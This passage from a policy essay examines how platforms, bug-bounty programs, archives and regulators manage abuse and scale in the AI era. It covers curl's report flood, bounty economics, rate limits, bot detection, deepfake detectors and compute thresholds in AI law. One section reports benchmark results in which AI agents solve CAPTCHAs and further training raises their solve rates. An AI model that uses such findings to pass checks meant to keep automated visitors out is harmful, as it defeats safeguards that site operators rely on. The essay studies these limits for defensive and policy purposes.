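Fake reports became rare, but the flood of submissions continued. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that AI-aided reports were now typically accurate, though far too wordy, and that ignoring them would leave users exposed. The curl project took no vulnerability reports in July 2026. By October it was getting about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (2026). That month the project capped each contributor at two open code changes and began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help. Such flaws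 made up more than 90% of submissions over the last few years, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

On November 5, curl received 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) explains that they came from a free scanning service, run by the AI company Anthropic, that curl had asked to join. The project's problem had changed from bad-faith reports to a shortage of reviewers' time, and a penalty for spam doesn't deter accurate reports. Unpaid reporting may also shift the work toward companies that can afford to scan other people's code for free.

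### Who gains when reporting becomes harder

Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether anti-spam rules benefit the software vendor that receives the reports. The vendor offers a bounty for severe flaws, and researchers race criminal attackers to find them. If a researcher finds a flaw first, the vendor pays the bounty and fixes it, but if an attacker does, the vendor suffers a breach. Researchers also bear a participation cost, which represents the deposit, the identity check or the time spent on a demonstration. Attackers don't bear this cost because they never use the reporting platform.

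A researcher's expected payoff, with *n* researchers taking part, is

π(*n*) = *K* · *P*(*n*) · (*r* + *p*) − ½*cα*².

Here *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains when the software is released, *P*(*n*) is the researcher's chance of finding it first when *n* researchers take part, *r* is the value of the reputation gained and *p* is the bounty. The last term is the cost of searching with effort *α*. Each extra researcher lowers everyone's chance of winning and so lowers the payoff. Researchers keep joining until the payoff equals the participation cost.

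In the base calibration, there are ten attackers, a breach costs the vendor 30 units, and the bounty is 20.46. Raising the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750 shrinks the pool of expert researchers from 25.81 to 8.79 (the model allows fractions of a person). Each remaining researcher has fewer rivals and searches about 17% harder, but total effort falls by 60%.

Attackers therefore win more races. Based on the published values, expected breach damage rises from about 8.6 to 12.2 units after the change, while bounty payments fall from about 4.5 to 2.1. The vendor ends up 1.18 units worse off overall, before counting the work of checking reports.

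That work, called triage, is where the vendor can gain. The model assumes that it costs *β* for each unit of the researchers' search effort. Total effort falls by about 5.57 units, so the vendor's costs change by

1.18 − 5.57*β*.

The two effects cancel out at a *β* of about 0.21. Vendors with a heavier triage burden than that gain from the rule, and the rest lose. A vendor can lose more when a breach would cost more. If a breach cost 100 units instead of 30, the loss without triage would be 11.01, and the break-even point would rise to 0.849.

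These results assume that the bounty stays the same. In the base calibration, a vendor that resets its bounty after each rule change never gains from the change, because it could already have shrunk the pool by paying less. A vendor can gain if people would take part even for nothing, because it then has no bounty left to cut. curl seems to have been in that position since February.

A platform could easily miss the harm because average success rates improve even as fewer flaws are found. Each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 0.0169 to 0.0230.

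Oyama and colleagues chose the calibration to match earlier examples rather than estimating it from data. A break-even point appeared in all fourteen sets of numbers they tried, although in five of them only because the pool of researchers collapsed entirely. The value of that point is much less certain. In the base calibration, attackers win most races, which seems too pessimistic. If they win between 5% and 50% of races, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and a vendor with a *β* of 0.2 no longer loses. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing researchers matters less.

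The model's largest omission is spam. It assumes every report comes from a genuine search, so it leaves out the benefit of keeping out junk and understates the case for the rules at a project like curl in 2025. It also treats all researchers as identical, so it can't show which of them leave. In practice, the burden of an identity check doesn't grow with the number of reports, so it would weigh more on a student with one report than on a security firm with hundreds.

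The paper offers vendors a test that doesn't depend on *β*. The rule has helped if the money saved on triage and bounties exceeds the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Failing the test doesn't show that the rule has done harm, because not every flaw that researchers miss leads to a breach.

### Flow-by-Flow

Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, deals with reviewers' time directly and ignores whether a submission is honest. It first estimates how much work a submission will cause from features that software can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. Each count is divided by the median for past applications in the field, and the score is

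*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

where each *x* is one of these ratios and each *w* a weight. With weights of one, an application at twice the median on all three features scores 8. One with ten times the usual claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because a low count can't cancel a high one. Ordinary applications score 1.

The institution then caps reviewers' time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over. Each verified person may make a set number of submissions, and those that score below a threshold go straight into the queue. To exceed either limit, a person has to wait in an office, showing identification at the start and the end. The wait is a base time, say two hours, multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. If the threshold were 1, the application that scored 8 would require 16 hours, which the applicant could split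 into several sessions. Each wait admits one submission.

Naito rejects charging money because wealth differs between people by orders of magnitude, while everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A fee high enough to limit a rich submitter would exclude many others. Deposits have the same defect, and if one deposit covers several submissions, the extra ones are free. Blockchains, shared ledgers on which users pay a fee per transaction, provide some evidence that fees don't always stop spam. *STARVESPAM* (Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one spam campaign on Bitcoin in 2015 spent over 200 bitcoins on fees.

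Rich applicants can still hire people to wait. Naito accepts this, arguing that they pay for the capacity they use and that the number of people they hire limits their volume. That limit is loose, because at two hours each, a thousand extra submissions take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one employee, and cost $60,000 at $30 an hour. In Naito's example, a submission is worth $10,000 and the wait is twice the base time. At the same wage, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter that submission. The cap still protects reviewers, but well-funded applicants can buy more places in the queue.

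The ethical burden falls on people who can't easily wait, including disabled applicants, those who live far from an office and those in poor countries. The office also collects identity records, and delay in a court can deny justice. Naito would fix the legal date of a submission at filing, so that inventors don't lose priority by waiting, and would add hardship waivers and a maximum wait. Naito still does not recommend adopting the waiting scheme, which is meant only to show that a mechanism without money or judgments about content is possible. Naito recommends starting with a limit on submissions per verified person.

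In Naito's simulations, the limit and the score together delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to game the score within about six years. With current language models, applicants could do this in a year or two, since rewriting an application to fit a page limit is a routine task for the models. Naito assumed the ranges for the growth rates, so the three-year figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

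### Four charges on one archive

This example compares the charges over a year at an invented archive. A student has one paper and $50 to spare, an independent researcher has six papers and $500, and a company has 200 papers and plenty of money. A paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, has 1,000 of them and expects to earn $40 per submission after allowing for rejections.

| Rule | Student | Independent researcher | Company | Paper mill |
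|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for every paper | excluded | $600, can afford only five papers | $20,000 | $100,000, stops |
| $100 from the third paper on | free | $400 | $19,800 | $99,800, stops |
| $100 deposit, lost if the paper is spam | excluded | $100 at a time, returned | $20,000, returned | stops if it loses more than 40% of deposits |
| Four-hour wait from the third paper on | free | 16 hours | 792 hours, or $23,760 at $30 an hour | 3,992 hours, continues if it can hire people for less than about $10 an hour |

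The deposit is cheapest for the independent researcher, who can submit one paper at a time. But somebody has to read each paper to decide whether to return the money, and a wrong decision costs an honest author $100. The student can't put up the deposit, even though it would be refunded. Waiting in a queue spares the student the deposit, but it deters the mill only where labor is expensive. At $5 an hour, a place in the queue costs the mill $20, half of what it expects to earn.

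A fee that starts with the third paper looks best here, because it stops the mill, costs the student nothing and takes none of the reviewers' time. It treats the independent researcher worst, though a waiver for authors without funding would help. Letting everyone choose between paying and waiting, as Tokarski's result might suggest, would also help the researcher, but the mill would choose to wait, which would cost it $20.

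The table assumes that each party submits under one name. If the company spread its papers over 100 employees, it would pay nothing, and the mill could do the same with 500 names.

### One allowance per person

Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to stop one person from using many names. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, then gives them a digital credential. The archive can allow two free papers per credential without learning the holder's name. Chotkan and colleagues mention BrightID, Gitcoin Passport and Proof of Humanity as projects that try to create such identities.

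The mill would then need 500 real people. It might find them, since two free places are worth $80 to it and it could offer somebody $50 to lend a credential. But it would have to recruit and pay each of them, and an archive could suspend any borrowed credential it caught. The company could still use its 100 employees, so even with equal allowances per person, a large organization would get more free places than a researcher who works alone.

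The credential's issuer becomes the new gatekeeper, as with the token issuers that websites might rely on. If it requires a passport, it excludes people without papers, and if it scans faces or eyes, it excludes those who refuse. A mistake or suspension locks the holder out of every site that relies on the credential. Sites will prefer the credential that most people already have, and people will get the one that most sites accept, so a single issuer could end up in control and start charging for it.

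Having several issuers reduces that control but also weakens the limit. With five independent issuers, one person could collect five credentials and submit ten free papers instead of two. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but Naito warns that sharing identity records between institutions would create a surveillance system. An archive can tolerate some duplicate credentials if each one allows only a few free papers. It can also offer people whom no issuer will certify another way to submit, such as an endorsement or a slower queue.

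## Detecting bots and fakes as evasion improves

Credentials require honest visitors to do some work to show that they are people, while detection leaves the work to the operator, who examines each visit or upload and estimates whether it comes from a bot or contains a fake. Most honest users do nothing extra and never notice the check. But abusers adapt to every improvement, so the operator has to keep paying for data and engineers just to maintain the same accuracy.

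Bot detection is a fixed cost that recurs every year. Suppose a good detector takes five engineers, who cost $1 million a year, and a platform has revenue of $10 million. If better bots force the platform to double the team, the cost rises from 10% to 20% of its revenue, and it will probably buy detection from another company instead. For a platform with revenue of $10 billion, the same cost would rise from 0.01% to 0.02%.

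### How a website recognizes a bot

Detection starts with the request. Every request carries a network address and traces of how the visitor's software set up the encrypted connection, and browsers normally add their name and version. The server also records the request's time and region of origin, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). The detector compares this fingerprint with those of known browsers and bots.

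The site then checks behavior, such as the pace of requests and, if the page runs scripts, how the visitor scrolls and moves the pointer. A statistical model combines all these signals into a score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a number between 0 and 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5 (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, *Broken Gates*, 2026). The site can then admit a low-scoring visitor, slow them down, show them a puzzle or block them.

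The signals describe typical users, so honest people who browse in unusual ways can score badly. Cloudflare mentions people who use screen readers and employees whose company routes all its traffic through a proxy. An operator can make allowances, for example by permitting 10 requests a second from an ordinary address and 100 from one that serves many people, but it has to guess which addresses are shared.

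A company that handles traffic for many websites can detect bots better than a single site can. Suppose one address fetches two pages from each of 1,000 randomly chosen websites. Each site receives only two harmless-looking requests. In December 2025, 20.9% of all websites routed their traffic through Cloudflare, according to W3Techs (2025), which surveys web technology, so Cloudflare would see about 418 of the 2,000 requests. Its competitor Fastly, with 0.9%, would see about 18. The scrapers that overran git.kernel.org spread their requests almost as thinly, which is why a single site has trouble recognizing them.

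### CAPTCHAs against current AI

When the score is doubtful, a site may show a CAPTCHA, a test that should be easy for people and hard for software. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that the idea was always economic, because the test takes a person little effort but is expensive to automate. That difference has been shrinking.

*COGNITION* (2025) treats a type of CAPTCHA as broken once AI models solve more than 40% of its puzzles on average at the first try. Even at 40%, a model given three independent tries would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues tested agents on ten types of CAPTCHA in *HLL*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 70% and Alibaba's Qwen-Max solved 9%. The agents did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the test also checked how they had reached the answer.

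Designers have responded with harder puzzles. Agents rarely passed those in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), published in February, but newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presented 125 puzzles that require an understanding of three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of them and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. Among the open-weight models tested, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, Kimi K3 did best, at 32.0%. Further training raised a much smaller model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%, so the puzzles may not keep bots out for long.

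A site could require three puzzles of the same kind instead of one. People solved all three versions of 84.8% of the puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 58.4% and Kimi K3 for 7.2%. Such a site would turn away about 15% of its honest visitors and still admit the strongest model more than half the time. At 33 seconds a puzzle, the test would also take each person more than a minute and a half. It would mostly stop abusers who can't afford the best models, and it would shut out people who can't see the pictures.

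Strong models can still fail simple tests. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, recounts a September 2026 report from Anthropic that one of its most powerful models went over the same images repeatedly until an odd-one-out CAPTCHA expired. That is one anecdote, and the overall trend is in the other direction. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, relays the results of a simulated year-long contest in which the defender changed its images every month and the solver recovered every time.

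### Small sites and their protectors

Most small sites can't keep up with this alone, so they buy protection. In 2025, 31.1% of sites used a bot protection service on their mobile pages, up from 26.5% a year earlier, according to the HTTP Archive, which regularly crawls the web to see how people build it. Zyte, a web-scraping company, counted who supplies these services, and Ousat and colleagues searched 350,174 landing pages for four of them.

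| Sites counted | Largest provider | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Sites behind a known reverse proxy, December 2025 (W3Techs) | Cloudflare, 81.9% | Amazon CloudFront, 6.3% |
| Sites with a recognizable anti-bot service (Zyte) | Cloudflare, 75.9% | Imperva, 9.1% |
| Sites with a CAPTCHA (Zyte) | Google's reCAPTCHA, 49.4% | Cloudflare's Turnstile, 39.4% |
| Landing pages with one of four services (Ousat and colleagues) | Google's reCAPTCHA, 92% | Cloudflare's Turnstile, 5% |

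The two CAPTCHA counts differ sharply on Turnstile, perhaps because sites often put CAPTCHAs on login pages, which a crawl of landing pages misses. In both counts, Google and Cloudflare together hold at least 88% of the market.

A reverse proxy sits between a website and its visitors. By July 2026, 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare's, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). Small sites depend on it most. W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as reverse proxy service broken down by ranking* (2026) reports that among sites with a known proxy, 82.4% used Cloudflare in March 2026, compared with 63.4% of those in the top 1,000. Sites also use proxies to load faster, so the need to block bots explains only part of Cloudflare's use.

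The arrangement is a good deal for a small site, since Cloudflare has a free plan and trains its detectors on a large share of the web. The entrenchment happens among the protection companies, because each new customer adds traffic, which improves detection and attracts more customers. The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it, because Cloudflare was already far ahead before AI crawlers became a nuisance. Rivals also seem to have room to grow. One of them, DataDome (2025), tested 16,900 popular sites and found 61.2% unprotected against even simple bots, though it has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells bot protection.

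### Who decides which bots are legitimate

Most sites welcome some bots, such as search crawlers and archives. Cloudflare keeps a list of "verified bots", whose operators have identified themselves, and in August 2025 it added a category for "signed agents". The signing method, Web Bot Auth, is open to anyone. An operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. Cloudflare says OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business sign requests this way.

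A signature stops impostors, but someone still has to decide whether to let the sender in. Many small sites probably rely on Cloudflare's settings for that decision. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots, accusing it of fetching pages from sites that had told it not to. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused requests made for individual users with crawling, and had blamed it for another company's traffic. Neither side could take the dispute to a neutral body.

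Critics of these lists object that a newcomer needs a private company's approval to count as legitimate on a large part of the web. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest because it handles the payments in pay per crawl. The company argues that no single gatekeeper should control who takes part, and that sites should choose whom to trust. An independent registry with published criteria and an appeals process would make its position more credible.

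### The crawler that sites can't block

A site can block most AI crawlers without losing many readers, but Google's crawler is an exception. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this crawler, Googlebot, collects pages both for search and for training AI, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google's search results. Googlebot made 4.5% of requests for web pages in 2025, while all the AI bots together made 4.2%, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025). Since 2023 sites have been able to tell Google not to train its Gemini models on their pages, but that setting did not cover AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results.

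The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted on this in June 2026 by ordering Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, and Google will offer the controls worldwide (Stan 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The order also covers AI Mode, Google's longer generated answers, and the Discover news feed, and gives Google nine months to comply, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (2026, *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*). The European Commission had opened an antitrust investigation into the same features in 2025. Two weeks after its first order, the CMA also required Google to rank ordinary results objectively and share data with other services (Saran 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*).

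These remedies govern how Google uses a page after copying it. Sites can keep Google's rivals from getting the page at all by blocking their crawlers. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, has pressed the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, which would let sites treat Google like its rivals. Cloudflare would also benefit, since Google might then have to pay Cloudflare's customers.

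Other companies share some of Google's privilege. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented facts, and then asked chatbots about the sites. Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, 10 repeated facts shown only to the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft or Brave. A publisher that wants to stay out of those chatbots may therefore have to leave search engines too. Twenty obscure sites are a small sample, but the finding suggests that search access is also valuable to companies that don't own a search engine.

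### Devices that vouch for their users

Device attestation lets a phone or browser maker vouch for the visitor. A chip in the device holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement that the device is genuine and its software is unmodified. An app or website then checks the signature. The visitor doesn't have to do anything, but an abuser who wants many identities needs many devices.

In 2023 Google engineers proposed bringing this to the whole web under the name Web Environment Integrity. Websites would have asked a third party, such as Google's app store service, to vouch for each browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the plan because it would have let websites refuse unusual browsers. The engineers had considered withholding this confirmation from perhaps 5–10% of visits, so that no site could rely on it completely. Google dropped the proposal that November.

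Attestation is still common. Android apps can check a device through Google's Play Integrity service, iPhone apps can use Apple's App Attest, and websites can accept the anonymous tokens that Apple's devices obtain. Phones running an alternative version of Android, such as the security-focused GrapheneOS, fail Google's stricter checks even though these phones may be safer than average. Phones that no longer get security updates can fail too.

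Google accounts can matter in a similar way without any formal attestation. Ousat and colleagues tested automated browsers and found that reCAPTCHA strongly favored an established Google account in a genuine Chrome browser. They did not test people without accounts, who presumably face more challenges.

Cloudflare proposes judging any such scheme by whether people anywhere can still build their own device and browser, run any operating system and reach the web. Play Integrity's stricter checks would fail this test. An operator that uses attestation can pass if it also accepts other evidence, such as a login.

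### Deepfakes and AI-written text

Detectors learn from examples of fakes, and every new image, voice or text generator produces examples that were not in their training data. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored lower on it than on earlier benchmarks, with a standard measure of accuracy falling by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

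A detector of AI-written text can do harm even when its error rate looks modest. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In a batch of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it after six months. Also in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written.

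Detectors have improved since. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that commercial products clearly beat an open-source one, and that the best made almost no mistakes on the study's samples. A large publisher or university can therefore pay for a detector that is updated for each new generator, while a small one may rely on a free tool that nobody has retrained. The free tool's errors lead to false accusations against writers and students, who did not choose it.

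### What copyright filtering cost YouTube

Few companies disclose what they spend on detection, but Google reported in 2018 that it had invested more than $100 million in Content ID, the YouTube system that compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright owners. That investment, made over eleven years, equaled about 0.9% of YouTube's 2018 advertising revenue of about $11 billion. The same amount would be twenty years' revenue for a video site that earns $5 million a year.

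Small platforms could buy a matching service from companies such as Audible Magic instead of building their own Content ID. There is also no good evidence that Content ID created YouTube's dominance, which began earlier. But Content ID does favor large copyright owners, because YouTube gives direct access only to those with a substantial catalog, and individual creators have to use simpler tools.

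The EU's 2019 copyright directive shows how hard it is to protect new platforms. It puts lighter duties on platforms less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million. A four-year-old platform with turnover of €1 million no longer qualifies, though the directive requires regulators to consider a platform's size. An exemption based on turnover alone would still cover the four-year-old platform.

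Copyright matching is also easier, because the system checks for copies of known works. A deepfake detector has to judge new material, so keeping it up to date probably takes more work and gives less certain results.

### Sharing the means of detection

*Shared hash databases* let platforms split the cost of recognizing known material. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, and lets qualified organizations use it for free. The software converts an image to a hash that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes the image, and the platform compares the hash with a list. When one member confirms an image, every other member can recognize it at almost no cost. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist content in 2016. But matching hashes can't identify a new fake, and a wrong entry can lead every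 participating platform to remove a lawful picture, so members need a way to challenge entries.

*Open-source safety tools* let small platforms share engineering work. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, from backers including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. It offers free software for reviewing reports and enforcing rules. It worked with OpenAI on two open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the platform writes. The smaller model runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A platform still needs somebody to operate the tools, and abusers can study the same code. The tools still seem worthwhile for a small platform that would otherwise have no detection.

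*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test that websites could use to identify AI agents without consulting a list of approved companies. The test is meant to admit agents that work for users and keep out simple scripts that flood a service with junk. The website's program picks random facts, writes them into a report of about 800 words and asks a question about it. The program can calculate the answer from the facts, but the visitor has to understand the text to answer.

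Eight language models, mostly small and cheap, answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. The server spent about a third of a millisecond on each test. This is a much better trade-off for the site than Kumar and colleagues' word puzzles, and it doesn't shut out agents that use cheap models.

It also costs abusers very little. An answer took about 1,650 tokens, or 0.05 cents at an illustrative price of 30 cents per million tokens. A spammer who earns 0.2 cents per message would carry on. The price per message falls if one answer covers many requests. Legitimate scripts, such as feed readers and archive crawlers, would fail unless the site exempted them.

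Xu and Li also tried to tell people, scripts and agents apart by their behavior alone. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best one labeled all 600 test visits correctly. However, only 24 of those visits were by people, and the same four people made all of them on a single shopping site. Xu and Li acknowledge that companies with a broad view of web traffic may have an advantage in building such classifiers. Any site can run the question test, but it has to keep its templates secret and replace them regularly, because scripts could learn to answer them. Small sites could share that work through a service that supplied fresh templates.

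## Choosing which developers a rule covers

Unlike website operators, who have to judge visitors as they arrive, lawmakers who regulate the companies that build AI models can exempt small developers from the start. They usually do so with a compute threshold, stated in FLOPs of training computation. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, but developers know it early. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a company has to reserve chips before a large training run starts but often discovers what the model can do only after training or even after release. A compute threshold therefore lets a regulator impose duties before anyone can misuse the model. Large training runs are also expensive,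 so small developers fall below the threshold without having to ask for an exemption.

### The duties at each level

The main examples are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. The two state laws use the same thresholds to decide which developers they cover, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

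| Law and level | Line | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOPs, if the model generates language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content |
| EU, model with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents |
| California and New York, frontier developer | 10²⁶ FLOPs | A basic report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
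| California and New York, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ FLOPs and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize risk assessments for each new model |

The EU's lower threshold comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Commission lists the duties on its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOPs as a systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

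In California and New York, the basic report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which would fit on one web page. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in immediate danger. California can fine only large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

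New York also makes large frontier developers register and pay a share of the program's running costs. If ten firms split a $10 million bill equally, a firm with $500 million in revenue would pay 0.2% of its revenue, and a firm with $100 billion would pay 0.001%. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would give every firm the same burden ratio.

### How many models and firms the lines catch

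In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs, from 12 developers, and 22 more that might have passed that mark. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 77 models above 10²⁵ (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10²⁶ (12 to 38). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10²⁶ by the same date, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

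These totals may differ from the number of models a regulator would have to supervise. They include older models and Chinese models that might not be available in Europe or the United States. Epoch AI counts all the models built from one training run as one, while a regulator might count each separately. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for Claude 3 Opus were too high by that factor, the true figure would be about 7 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold.

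The number of firms is much smaller. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American companies are building the most advanced systems. Most of these are probably large frontier developers under the state laws. The tier below, for firms that train a huge model but earn less than $500 million, would mainly contain well-funded start-ups with few customers so far.

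### What California gave up

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill covered models that took 10²⁶ FLOPs and more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might become just as dangerous, so a rule for the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

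Early versions of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. In September 2025 legislators raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Finally, they removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead recommend updates to the legislature each year from 2027.

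Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million spared smaller firms. A company with revenue of $300 million can now train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. But most of the other changes also eased the requirements on the largest companies, and protecting small firms was no longer a good reason for those changes once the threshold had risen. An audit costing $1 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a firm just above the threshold. Legislators could have kept the audits only for firms above it.

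Business groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the bill's coverage depended on a developer's size instead of its models' risk. They argued that small companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. Covering such companies would also have raised costs for large firms' smaller rivals, but the argument has independent support. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after the veto, warned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size and also cited DeepSeek.

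Anthropic supported the bill, which it said would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. Salop and Scheffman warned that such a rule can favor a leading firm by raising its rivals' costs, but the bill's exemption for smaller firms removes most of that advantage.

### How a fixed line drifts

The largest training runs grow every year, so a fixed threshold on training compute that at first covers only the leading developers later covers many of the companies behind them. Kumar and Manning forecast how fast this happens. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median results.

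| End of year | All models above 10²⁵ FLOPs | All models above 10²⁶ FLOPs | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The first two columns are running totals. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives about 22 new models above 10²⁵ in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years. In the data, models in each tenfold size range have together received about ten times as much computing as those in the range below, so each range gets roughly the same number of new models, about 15 a year. The largest model grows by about 0.6 of a tenfold step each year, which widens the range above a fixed threshold by the same amount. The threshold therefore covers about 0.6 × 15 = 9 more new models than the year before.

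The 90% interval for 2028 runs from 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning fitted much of their forecasting model to only a few years of data. They also used a database that leaves out many lesser-known models, so their median forecasts are probably too low.

Training costs give a rough idea of which developers the line reaches. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If training cost $30 million, 10²⁶ FLOPs would have cost about $83 million, close to SB 1047's $100 million threshold. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the price of computing falls at that rate, 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about $31 million in 2026 and $11 million in 2028. For 10²⁵ FLOPs, the cost would be about $3.1 million in 2026 and $1.1 million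 in 2028, which a modest start-up could raise.

The threshold has been a political problem in Europe because it also covers European start-ups. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to relieve local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and its research center published studies on the threshold and alternatives in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

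Drift also adds to the regulator's workload. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Each person would have about two of the forecast 77 models, rising to nearly five by the end of 2028 without more hiring. Some of those models will never reach the European market, but the unit would still have less time for the riskiest ones.

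### A line that moves with the largest model

The last column of the table shows the alternative. Every three months, say, the regulator finds the largest existing model and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The number of new models covered stays at about 15 a year, and small developers stay below the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

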